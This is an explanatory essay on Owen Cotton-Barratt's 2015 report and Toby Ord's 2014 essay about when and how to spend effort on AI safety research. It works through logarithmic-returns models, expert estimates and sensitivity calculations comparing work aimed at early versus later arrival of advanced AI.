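# Owen Cotton-Barratt's "Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time" and the value of early AI safety work

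## What question did the report take up, and what had Toby Ord already argued?

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked how people who want to prevent the worst global catastrophes should spread their work over the coming decades. His short technical report, from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used risk from artificial intelligence as its main case. He built on an essay written the year before by Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute. Ord had recommended that people spend the early years mostly on finding the right direction and building up strength, and leave most research on particular dangers for later. Cotton-Barratt accepted much of this and gave a reason to start some of that research early.

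A researcher in 2015, or a foundation with money for a few researchers, had to decide how to prepare for advanced AI without knowing whether it was ten years away or sixty. The researcher could start on the technical problem of making such a system safe, or she could spend the same years training students, raising money, or finding out whether AI was the right danger to worry about. If AI arrived in ten years, her students would barely have finished their training by the time anyone needed a solution, but if it took sixty, her technical work might concern a kind of machine that nobody ended up building.

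An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. An asteroid that wiped out intelligent life would be one such catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a less obvious one in which a totalitarian regime takes over the earth, leaves no chance of escape, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills the remaining population. In their view, most of the damage happened when the regime took hold, long before extinction. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the total value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

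Work against such risks can be object-level or meta-level. Object-level work addresses the problem itself. Cotton-Barratt's example is research on the value-loading problem, which is how to give an AI system the goals people want it to have. Meta-level work makes later work better or more plentiful, for instance by encouraging more people to take up careers in AI safety.

Comparing the two requires the idea of marginal value, which is the expected benefit of one more unit of work, given all the other work that will be done. A tenth researcher may try an approach that the other nine had no time for, while a thousandth is more likely to repeat someone else's work. An extra year of work can therefore add fairly little even when the problem is extremely important.

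### The author and his two institutions

Cotton-Barratt took a doctorate in pure mathematics at Oxford and worked as an academic mathematician before turning to methods for comparing different actions, including their long-term effects (*Owen Cotton-Barratt*, profile on the Effective Altruism website). By September 2016, he was also director of research at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*). He and Ord both wrote partly for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

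The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. It brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study "big-picture questions for human civilization", in the words of its closing statement, and it helped develop ideas including existential risk. According to the same statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

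The Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt's other affiliation on the report, was much smaller. Katja Grace (2014), in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*, wrote up what he told her about it in March 2014, when he was its lead researcher. The project was new and had the equivalent of roughly one and a half people working full time. It aimed to advise policy makers and philanthropists on which broad areas deserve their effort. Cotton-Barratt was then working on how to estimate the returns from a project of unknown difficulty. His example was nuclear fusion, where people have to decide how much to spend with some idea of how good it would be but very little idea of how difficult it is. That work later supplied a central assumption of the 2015 report.

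He also told Grace that he favoured putting numbers on such questions, because an explicit model lets people argue about what is wrong with it. But he worried that people trust numbers too readily and may never notice a factor that the modeller left out. He thought that for long-term effects, even the best available models might be worse than a careful argument in words.

### Ord's reason to wait

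The project also published the essay to which Cotton-Barratt responded, Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, dated 3 July 2014. Ord began by observing that work on these risks will probably go on for decades, and that the value of an hour's work can depend greatly on when it is done. He described five effects. One of them, which he called nearsightedness, favours delay.

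Ord's example is a woman who believes that AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the most important risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers were about to do the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more than technical research. In each case she would have wasted part of the decade. Ord thinks she exposed herself to bad luck that she could have avoided by waiting until she knew more, though he does not blame her for failing to foresee the future.

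The general claim is that the further in the future a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to deal with it. If early and late work were otherwise the same, a given amount of labour would be worth more the later it was done.

### Ord's reasons to start early

Other things do differ, and Ord's remaining four effects all favour an early start for some kinds of work.

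Course-setting means working out which direction an effort should take and steering it that way. Ord imagines effective altruists training many specialists to fight one risk when people with more general skills would serve them better. Each year on the wrong course adds to the loss, so an earlier correction is worth more. He counts his own essay as course-setting.

A similar argument applies to self-improvement. A university degree is more useful at the start of a career than near its end, because more working years remain to use it. Ord also counts better time management and political influence as self-improvement, if the gains last and take little effort to maintain. Organisations can improve themselves too, and he singles out anything that makes an organisation or movement less likely to collapse.

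Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. The simplest way is to put money in the bank or the stock market. Ord notes that with a real return of a few percent a year, the invested proceeds of an hour's work would pay for twice as much labour in two or three decades. At 3 percent, money doubles in about 23 years. Fundraising may bring faster growth, but only until fundraisers have used up a good part of the easy opportunities.

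Ord's most important example was movement-building. People who join a cause recruit others, who recruit others in turn, and Ord thought that a movement could grow by more than ten percent a year until it had reached most of the people it could easily interest. He guessed that one early hour of this work could well produce a hundred hours later. A recruiter would achieve that ratio by spending 100 hours persuading one person to give five years of full-time work, or about 10,000 hours. But the calculation holds only if that person would not have joined anyway, which is the same doubt that Ord raised about early research.

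Ord warned that a movement that expands too fast may change its core values or become more likely to fall apart. Growth also levels off. He gave the example of an organisation whose yearly fundraising, after costs, rose from $10,000 to $1,000,000 and then plateaued. He suggested that such a rise looks more like a lasting self-improvement than continuing exponential growth.

The last effect, serial depth, concerns work in which each stage must be complete before the next can begin. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, no matter how many builders there are. If safety from some risk depends on a long chain of new and deep research, adding many researchers near the end may not make up for a late start.

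Of the four effects, only serial depth favours early object-level work for its own sake. It was also the effect Ord was least sure about. The business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most, which would hardly justify starting several decades ahead. He did not know how much earlier the research would have to begin, or whether the gain would outweigh the risk of working on the wrong problem.

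### How much the timing might matter

Putting the effects together, Ord recommended more meta-level work over the following decade and more object-level research on specific risks in the decades after that. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for building up money, political influence and committed supporters, since people can direct them to whatever proves important. He expected the best career advice to change accordingly, from movement-building or course-setting to gathering flexible resources, and finally to specialist technical work.

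Ord's estimates were rough guesses with no data behind them. He found it "quite plausible" that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and equally plausible that labour spent on growth or on a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If one measures both guesses against an hour of specific research at the later date, they imply a hundredfold difference between two ways of spending an hour in 2014. Ord said that quantitative models might bring large gains.

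The case also rests on a forecast, for which Ord relied on a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked four groups of experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and 170 of the 549 people they asked replied (Ord gives the number as 174). The median respondent saw an even chance of this by 2040. Among the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors, the median was 2050. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI lay roughly 25 to 35 years ahead, which left a lot of time for growth to bring benefits and made it hard to see which research would help.

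This forecast reflected its time, and Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI tend to fall about 25 years in the future, whenever they are made. Later forecasts use different thresholds, so they are not exactly comparable. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord puts his median for AI that transforms the world at 2038, which is nearly the same year as in the survey but only 12 years after he wrote. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI systems that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

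Ord's essay did not mention that the survey's respondents also gave the years by which they saw a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of such a machine. The medians were 2022 and 2075, so the typical expert saw a one in ten chance of one within about a decade of the survey. A plan that starts with ten years of mostly meta-level work would have come too late in that case.

### Ord's exceptions

Ord did see value in some early research. Specialists may need to study a risk to learn whether it is credible, or which part of it deserves attention. Early papers may earn the subject enough academic respect to attract mainstream researchers, who would then do far more work than the pioneers. And a movement with no concrete results would have trouble raising funds or keeping its members. In all these cases, Ord values the early research more for its contribution to course-setting, self-improvement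 and growth than for solving any part of the problem.

Readers who replied to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum that July raised objections. One argued that a group that only talks about research attracts people who like to talk, and that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do it. The reader also thought that people learn things from concrete work that they couldn't learn from any amount of planning, and pointed out that a movement may disband before its long-term investments produce results. The first two points fit among Ord's exceptions, and only the last challenges his ordering.

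Another reply, closer to Cotton-Barratt's argument, was that a person who works early does a larger share of the total work if AI comes soon. Ord accepted the point when Cotton-Barratt put a version of it to him. In a note at the end of the copy on the institute's website, Ord calls it "a major additional reason" for early object-level work.

### The two questions of the 2015 report

Cotton-Barratt took up Ord's question of when it is best to do different kinds of work. He agreed that Ord's considerations largely favour meta-level work in the short term and object-level work later, and asked how far uncertainty about when a danger will arrive should shift that balance.

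His other question was which risks people should work on, given that some may arrive much earlier than others. To make this manageable, he compared two versions of a single risk. In the AI-soon case, roughly human-level AI first arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the AI-later case, it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. He left out the possibility that it takes longer still, because work in 2015 would then probably matter less. He acknowledged that the 20-year line was somewhat arbitrary, but it marked roughly where he thought the best strategies would start to differ. He wrote that almost everyone agreed AI was much more likely to come later than soon, and he asked whether that settled which case the next researcher should work on.

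## Why might an early danger deserve more work than its probability suggests?

Cotton-Barratt thought that AI-soon might deserve more work than its low probability suggests, because an extra year of research might do much more good in that case. Suppose AI-soon is a fifth as likely as AI-later, but a year of research aimed at AI-soon is five times as likely to prevent a catastrophe if that case occurs. A year spent on either case then has the same expected value.

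Cotton-Barratt's argument starts from uncertainty about when AI will arrive. If people knew that it would arrive in 2060, they could plan backwards from that year and would not need to prepare for an earlier arrival. Nobody knew the date in 2015, and Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows it now.

People will also do less total work on the problem if AI arrives early. A constant group of 20 people would put in 200 researcher-years if AI arrived after ten years, and 1,000 if it arrived after fifty. If the group grew by 10 percent a year, the totals would be about 320 and 23,000. Cotton-Barratt also expected more work in the later case because people in a richer world might give the problem more attention.

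The remaining premise is that returns diminish, so a year of work adds less when more has already been done. One more year therefore does more good if AI comes early, when less work will have been done. Cotton-Barratt adds that people working today are in a privileged position, because only they can deal with the early dangers, whereas many others will have a chance to deal with the late ones.

Early safety work is worth less if AI comes late, because the people who start early are then roughly just taking the easy tasks and leaving the hard ones to their successors. Somebody would have done the easy tasks anyway, so the world gains only one more year of work at the end of a long effort, when the easy ideas have gone. If AI comes early, the effort ends while fairly easy tasks remain, so an extra year of work achieves more.

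A reader raised the point about larger shares in a comment on Ord's essay on 5 July 2014. In the reader's example, AI might arrive in 10 or 50 years, and most safety research would happen after the first 20. The conclusion depends on diminishing returns, which the comment leaves out. A larger share matters only if the work is also more likely to make a difference, because half of an effort that achieves nothing is still worth nothing.

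Cotton-Barratt concluded from this argument that people should start some object-level work earlier than they otherwise would and put more work into risks that might arrive early. He left open whether this outweighs the case for growth, since an hour spent growing the field could still be more useful if there is time for the many later hours of work it brings in.

Cotton-Barratt also gave a reason for early object-level work that does not depend on diminishing returns. Humanity may not be around to face the later risks, or an unforeseen event may ruin the long-term preparations. If the chance of either were 0.5 percent a year, preparations needed in ten years would have a 95 percent chance of surviving until then, and those needed in fifty years would have a 78 percent chance. At that rate, the effect is small compared with a fivefold or tenfold difference in marginal value. His probability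 of facing a late risk already includes the chance that humanity survives until then, so only the chance of ruined preparations should be discounted separately, to avoid counting humanity's survival twice.

### Two uses of nearsightedness

Ord argued for delay from nearsightedness by comparing work on one danger at different dates, but Cotton-Barratt compared work done at the same date on dangers that might arrive at different times. A researcher in 2015 could make better guesses about an AI system built in 2025 than about one built in 2065, so here nearsightedness favours work on AI-soon.

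Research on the AI of 2065 might be worth more if people did it in 2055, but a researcher choosing a project in 2015 might still do better to prepare for AI in 2025. Cotton-Barratt suggested that people preparing for AI soon could make assumptions about what kind will arrive, so that at least some cases are solved, while those with more time might prefer a more comprehensive approach. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* likewise finds that detailed plans based on existing techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon.

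However, this advantage depends on how accurate the guesses are. If AI came early because of a breakthrough that nobody foresaw, work based on the systems of 2015 could prove just as misdirected as work on AI in the distant future.

### Where the diminishing returns come from

Cotton-Barratt had worked out his case for diminishing returns in a series of posts on problems of unknown difficulty. In the first, from 2014, he contrasts his fusion example with giving every child a laptop. People can estimate the resources needed for the laptops fairly well, but they don't know the resources needed for fusion, or for writing down a concrete description of human values, even to within a factor of ten.

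Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a difficulty, which is the amount of resources needed to solve it completely, and that spending less achieves nothing. Since people don't know the difficulty, they can only assign probabilities to it. He takes this ignorance to mean, roughly, that no tenfold range has more than a 30 percent chance of containing the true difficulty.

The simplest distribution of this kind is flat on a logarithmic scale, so that a difficulty between 10 and 100 is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. Let x be the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest. The chance of success by the time people have spent z, for any z between x and y, is the share of the logarithmic range that they have covered:

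chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve is the chance that one more unit of resources makes the difference:

marginal chance at z = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

Suppose the difficulty lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, which gives these values:

| Total work (researcher-years) | Chance of success by then | Chance that one more year makes the difference |
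|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 0.0072 |
| 100 | 33% | 0.00072 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.000072 |
| 10,000 | 67% | 0.0000072 |

Returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of the total work adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success. Doubling a total of 100 researcher-years takes another 100, and doubling 1,000 takes another 1,000, so each extra year adds a tenth as much at the larger total. If AI-soon leaves time for 100 researcher-years and AI-later for 1,000, an extra year is worth ten times as much in the early case. This ratio doesn't depend on x and y as long as both totals fall between them.

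People who have spent 100 researcher-years without success can rule out every difficulty below 100, which raises the chance that the next researcher-year succeeds from 0.00072 to about 0.0011. But the chances at all higher totals rise by the same factor of 1.5, so the comparison between an early and a late arrival doesn't change.

Cotton-Barratt also considers someone who doesn't know even the scale of the problem. This leads to a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and a long tail of very high difficulties. After z units of work without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z, where α sets how quickly the tail thins out. This chance is again proportional to one over the total work done. He saw no obvious way to choose α except by looking at a broad class of already solved problems. Viewed from today, the chance that a given future unit will solve the problem falls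 somewhat faster than one over the total, because earlier work may already have solved it.

So far the curve describes only what people should expect before they know the answer. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt argues that the actual results of a whole research field can follow the same pattern. He assumes that the field's problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Ten problems of difficulty 10 then take 100 units of work, ten of difficulty 100 take 1,000, and both sets bring the same benefit. Each further set takes ten times as much work as the one before.

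Returns are approximately logarithmic whether researchers start with the easiest problems or with those that offer the most benefit for their cost. The approximation is less accurate if they work on everything at once. Cotton-Barratt modelled this case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, the marginal value of more work fell by a factor of about 1.4, rather than the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would give, because researchers could concentrate on fewer and fewer remaining problems. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubted that this exception matters much in practice, since real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

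*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses evidence from drug approvals, the history of research progress and experience curves, which track how production costs fall as an industry gains practice. It is unclear how well this carries over to AI safety. A new drug helps patients even if the next one fails, whereas one unsolved part of the safety problem might be enough for a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the approximation can break down near the beginning of a field, and AI safety was at that stage in 2015.

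### Where the premise is weak

The argument holds only if the necessary work could be finished before an early arrival. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with an unknown part and a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of work. Suppose making AI safe is like this, and an early arrival leaves time for only 500. An extra year of work then achieves nothing in the early case, however neglected it is, and is valuable only as preparation for a later arrival. I think of this as the reverse of the usual worry that extra work adds little in a crowded field, and it seems the most serious of the objections.

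The opposite can happen at the top of the range. If people know a slow, repetitive method that is sure to succeed after 100,000 units of work, then a little more work adds a great deal to a long effort that would otherwise fall just short of that total.

A problem may also be impossible to solve, or far from being solved. In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the value of work on a problem by the probability that anyone will ever solve it, which is close to zero for building a perpetual motion machine. He adjusts separately for problems like sending people to other stars, which nobody expects to solve soon. The first adjustment matters when comparing AI with another risk, but it cancels out when comparing AI that arrives soon with AI that arrives later, if the problem is equally soluble in both cases. The second adjustment still matters in that comparison, because a solution might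 depend on tools that will exist only in the later case.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) uses an economic model without a threshold. A solver spends resources to think up approaches, some valid and some flawed, and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. Flawed approaches never work, while valid ones succeed after a random time that is shorter on average if the problem is easy. Until one succeeds, the solver cannot tell whether the failures are due to flawed approaches or a hard problem.

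Wu proves that the solver should alternate between trying new approaches and returning to ones it had dropped. In one numerical example, it leaves the first approach at time 1.06, works on a second until 2.12, and then divides its effort between the two until 2.25. The solver never stops generating new approaches if hard problems are merely slow, but stops after a finite number if they are impossible.

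Wu's model has no deadline, so it does not rank work for AI arriving soon against work for AI arriving later, but its simplest case bears on whether extra work is worth less late in a long effort. When the solver knows how hard the problem is, it spends the same effort on each approach and never returns to an old one, and the hundredth approach is as promising as the first. Extra work late in the effort is then worth less only because somebody may already have succeeded. If the problem is so hard that even a long effort will probably fail, an extra year is worth nearly the same whether AI arrives soon or later, and the more probable scenario should come first. The steep decline in Cotton-Barratt's table therefore depends on the problem's difficulty actually being uncertain across several orders of magnitude. It does not depend on assuming a threshold for success, since with a success rate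 that is equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, the marginal chance of success also falls roughly as one over the total work.

Another difficulty is that people must do some work in sequence. Nate Soares, in *A note about differential technological development*, imagines that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AI is 26 years away, losing two of those years is fatal, even if all the other research gets done.

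On these numbers, Cotton-Barratt's recommendation to start at once still holds, but his recommendation to aim at AI-soon does not, because nobody can finish 25 years of sequential work within 20. People disagree about how much safety research is sequential. One reader replied to Soares that his examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. Another answered that nobody yet understands the problem well enough to treat it as engineering.

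The argument also assumes that a problem's possible difficulties are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) derives the same formula and uses it to warn people against assuming that their own effort will be the one that solves a problem. The wider the range of possible difficulties, the less likely any given effort is to make the difference. The post acknowledges that the true distribution is almost certainly not flat on a logarithmic scale, and that a partial solution may have some value. Cotton-Barratt had also called the flat distribution a crude approximation, off by not much more than a factor of two over the central range of his example. An error of that size would not overturn a tenfold advantage, but it could reverse a small one.

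### Which way people are likely to err

Because explicit models can be brittle, Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would, if nobody corrected them, put too much or too little work into scenarios where AI arrives soon. He thought either was possible. People like things that are close and concrete, which might draw them towards these scenarios, but they also hate being wrong and looking silly, which might put them off.

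Cotton-Barratt illustrated the second tendency with a 1 percent chance that AI comes soon. If it doesn't, people will probably look back with a better understanding and conclude that the chance had been far below 1 percent, perhaps effectively zero. A researcher who had spent twenty years preparing for early AI would then seem to have wasted them, even if the decision was sound at the time. Cotton-Barratt thought this tendency probably had a stronger effect than the first, and took it as a further reason to seek more work that assumes AI comes soon.

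He offered no data on how researchers choose their projects, so this argument rests on a judgement about psychology and is weaker than the one from diminishing returns. He also saw a risk in acting on it. If work on AI-soon grew large enough to suggest that its supporters were confident of an early date, twenty years without AI arriving could discredit them and make it harder to win attention for the more likely later case. He thought people could guard against this.

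The balance may also have changed since Ord's essay. In January 2026, a reader returning to it complained that people who expect AI risk soon had become more dominant in the discussion than the reader's confidence in their view would justify.

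## What do the report's two models show, and how firm are their results?

Cotton-Barratt built two small models to weigh the higher marginal value of work on an early danger against that danger's lower probability. Each divides the value of one more unit of work on AI-soon by the value of one more unit on AI-later. He compared only ways of reducing existential risk, so he did not have to decide how much that reduction is worth relative to other good things. He chose the models to err in opposite directions. The direct-value model assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work other people do later, while the growth model assumes that it has a very strong effect.

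### The direct-value model

S stands for the AI-soon safety problem and L for the AI-later one. For either problem X:

- p(X) is the probability that people will face X.
- m(X) is the probability that one more unit of work on X solves it.
- v(X) is the expected value of that unit, which equals p(X) × m(X).
- r(X) is the total relevant work that people will have done on X by the time they need a solution, if X is the problem they face.
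- n(X) is the relevance of work done today, compared with work done when AI is nearly here. It allows for nearsightedness.

With logarithmic returns, the chance that one more unit solves a problem is proportional to one over the total work. Cotton-Barratt therefore takes m(X) to be proportional to n(X)/r(X), which gives:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

A result above 1 favours AI-soon.

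The appendix generalises the formula to any two existential risks and adds a constant, c(X), that depends on how widely a problem's possible difficulties range. If the possible difficulties span six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, their constants differ by a factor of 2. Cotton-Barratt thought this difference small enough to leave the constant out of the simple version.

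### The growth model

Suppose instead that the total work on each problem grows exponentially, because existing work attracts more people and money. If somebody raises the total by 1 percent today, it stays 1 percent higher from then on. Let h(X) be all the work done on X so far, g its growth rate and T the number of years until people need a solution. The total by then is h × e^(gT), and with logarithmic returns the chance of success depends on its logarithm:

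ln(h × e^(gT)) = ln(h) + gT

One more unit of work today raises ln(h) by about 1/h and doesn't change gT, so the unit's value doesn't depend on the date.

For example, if people have done 100 researcher-years of work, one more adds 1 percent. If AI arrives when the total is 1,000, that 1 percent has become 10 extra researcher-years. If AI arrives later, when the total is 100,000, it has become 1,000. That is a hundred times as much extra work, but each extra researcher-year then adds only a hundredth as much to the chance of success.

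What remains is the probability of each problem and how much work it has already had:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

In the appendix, Cotton-Barratt also multiplies by the ratio of the two growth rates, which he left out of the simple version because it is probably close to 1. It isn't clear why the ratio is needed under his stated assumptions, since g and T both drop out of the calculation.

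### The estimates and the results

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the four ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The researchers gave their probability estimates after a discussion and their other estimates without one.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of each case | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
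| r(L)/r(S) | Total work by the time AI arrives | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

A probability ratio of 0.22 means that, if AI arrives within 70 years, it has an 18 percent chance of arriving in the first 20. At least half of the eight estimates lay between 0.17 and 0.22, but the highest, 1.7, implies a 63 percent chance.

The medians give these results:

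- Direct-value model: 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3
- Growth model: 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

So an extra unit of work is about three times as valuable on AI-soon as on AI-later if it attracts no further work. If only growth counts, it is about 1.5 times as valuable on AI-later as on AI-soon.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and drew four conclusions. Of these, he was most confident that work on AI-soon and work on AI-later have roughly similar value, meaning that neither is better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity in one is therefore often worth more than a typical opportunity in the other.

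He also concluded that work on AI-later is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, and that people should design it with that in mind. For AI-soon, he was less sure how the two benefits compare. His third conclusion, which he called weak, is that people should give more attention to AI-soon. He thought better estimates of the ratios could be valuable, because hardly anyone had studied them and switching from one researcher's estimates to another's might reverse the answer.

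Cotton-Barratt called the models "quite crude" and was hesitant to take their output at face value. The appendix ends with a warning that the results depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

### How much the inputs matter

The remaining calculations in the discussion of the two models use Cotton-Barratt's formulas and estimates but do not appear in his report.

Combining all the lowest estimates, and then all the highest, gives a range of about 0.12 to 153 for the direct-value model and 0.17 to 17 for the growth model. These ranges are too wide to be much use, and probably no single researcher held all the extreme views at once. The ranges are only loosely compatible with the first conclusion, since a factor of 153 is more than two orders of magnitude.

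In the direct-value model, AI-soon comes out ahead in 19 of the 25 combinations of the five relevance estimates and five estimates of total work when the median probability ratio is used, and in 17 with the lowest ratio. In the growth model, AI-later comes out ahead under three of the five estimates of past work at either probability. I therefore trust the direction of the direct-value result more than the figure of 3.3, provided that returns are logarithmic. The growth result is close enough to 1 that a factor of 2 from the omitted constant c could reverse it.

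The growth model also leaves out nearsightedness, which is reasonable if early work matters mainly because of the people it attracts. But if today's work on AI-soon is 1.5 times as relevant and its value rises in proportion, the growth model's result rises from 0.66 to 0.99, making the two cases about equal.

All of these estimates came from colleagues at one institute, so they may share the same mistakes.

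### What if returns diminish more slowly?

If the marginal value of work falls as one over the square root of the total amount of work, ten times as much work makes an extra unit about 3.2 times less valuable, rather than ten times. The direct-value result is then 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.16, or about 1.04, and the preference for AI-soon disappears.

Some funders assume that returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2021 figure from the foundation Open Philanthropy's model of donations through the charity evaluator GiveWell. In that model, marginal value is inversely proportional to the total to the power 0.375. But Open Philanthropy tends to assume logarithmic returns for its grantmaking in general, citing Cotton-Barratt's work.

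With slower returns, the date no longer drops out of the growth model. A 1 percent increase is worth more when the total is larger, which favours AI-later. If the total is ten times as large in the later case, as in the median estimate, the results are:

| Marginal value falls as | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|
| One over the total (logarithmic) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| One over the square root of the total | 1.04 | 0.21 |
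| One over the total to the power 0.375 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| No fall | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The direct-value model favours AI-soon only if the power is above about 0.48.

The post derives such curves by assuming that there are few excellent ways to spend money and many poor ones. In a comment on it, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he still leaned towards his own assumption for the difficulty of important research breakthroughs. He thought the alternative might suit research funding better, since a funder can always find plenty of mediocre projects. The distinction seems sensible, but a funder choosing between AI-soon and AI-later has to think about both breakthroughs and funding.

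### Uncertainty about the total work

How much work other people will do is also uncertain. Cotton-Barratt notes that the direct-value model should therefore use the expected value of 1/r, which can be very different from one over the expected value of r.

Suppose people will do 100 researcher-years of work if AI comes soon, and are equally likely to do 100 or 1,900 if it comes later. If the value of an extra year is proportional to one divided by the total, it is 0.01 for AI-soon and about 0.0053 for AI-later, the average of 1/100 and 1/1,900. An extra year is therefore worth 1.9 times as much on AI-soon. Using the expected total of 1,000 for AI-later would wrongly give a ratio of 10, because most of the value of extra work on AI-later comes from the possibility that the field stays small. Replacing 10 with 1.9 lowers the direct-value result from 3.3 to 0.63.

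Uncertainty about the total in the early case has the opposite effect, but the later total is probably harder to predict because small differences in growth have more time to build up. The correction therefore probably favours AI-later, unless the researchers already allowed for it in their estimates.

A footnote gives a related warning against averaging the final ratio. If AI-soon work is equally likely to be ten times or a tenth as valuable as AI-later work, the average ratio is 5.05. The average of the inverse ratio is also 5.05, so each kind of work seems about five times as valuable as the other. The solution is to calculate the expected value of each kind separately and then divide.

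### Unbroken growth and separate problems

The growth model assumes that work on each problem keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives, and that past work drives the growth. Cotton-Barratt thought both assumptions were probably unrealistic and said they favour AI-later.

A plateau can have a large effect. Suppose the yearly amount of work on AI-later grows by 10 percent a year for 20 years and then stays constant. Raising the total by 1 percent today brings the plateau forward by about five weeks. Forty years after growth stops, the total is only about 0.2 percent higher than it would have been. The early contribution is then worth about a fifth as much for AI-later, and the growth result changes from 0.66 to about 3.2 in favour of AI-soon.

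If the field grows for outside reasons, such as new AI products alarming people, early work attracts less of the later effort and the direct-value model is closer to the truth. This also favours work on scenarios where AI arrives soon.

Cotton-Barratt also treats the two problems as independent. He called this assumption unrealistic too, but wasn't sure which way it biases the results. I think it slightly undervalues work on AI-soon. A researcher who prepares for early AI can carry on if it doesn't arrive, and some of her results may still be useful, but slow preparations for late AI may not be ready in time to help with early AI. In the growth model, work on AI-soon is as valuable as work on AI-later if about a third of its value carries over to AI-later and nothing carries over in the other direction. Less would carry over if the early research depended on a kind of AI that people had since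 abandoned.

### Between the two models

A unit of work is worth far more in the growth model, where it leads to many others, but the ratios 3.3 and 0.66 don't reflect this difference. Taking a value roughly halfway between them, which would favour AI-soon slightly, could therefore mislead.

Suppose people have done 1 unit of work on AI-soon and will have done 10 by the time it arrives. The median ratios then imply 3 units of past work on AI-later and an eventual total of 100. If we set p(L) and n(L) to 1, an extra unit has these values, on a common scale:

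| | AI-soon | AI-later |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-value model | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Growth model | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Even chance of either model | 0.13 | 0.17 |

AI-later remains ahead even if both models are equally likely to be right. AI-soon moves ahead only if the growth model has less than about a 17 percent chance of being right. That threshold depends on the assumed tenfold growth in AI-soon work. Even without that assumption, a good chance that work leads to much more work largely determines which comes out ahead.

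The third conclusion is therefore weaker than it appears from the two headline numbers. It is strongest for technical work that is unlikely to attract other people, and weakest for work that mainly builds the field. The second conclusion is firmer. On these numbers, growth makes a unit of AI-later work 33 times as valuable, compared with about 7 times for AI-soon work.

### A later model of when to spend

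In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked how quickly a funder should spend money on making AGI go well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Their calculation combined growth, direct work and an uncertain arrival date for AGI. How to divide work between AI-soon and AI-later is a different question, though many of the same considerations matter.

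In their model, a single funder controls all the money available for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder can spend money on research or on influence over AI developers, or save it. Savings grow by 20 percent a year at first and eventually by 8.5 percent. Spending has diminishing returns within each year, so doubling a year's research budget produces only about 1.23 times as much new research. Old research loses about 3 percent of its value a year. Influence has a half-life of less than three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

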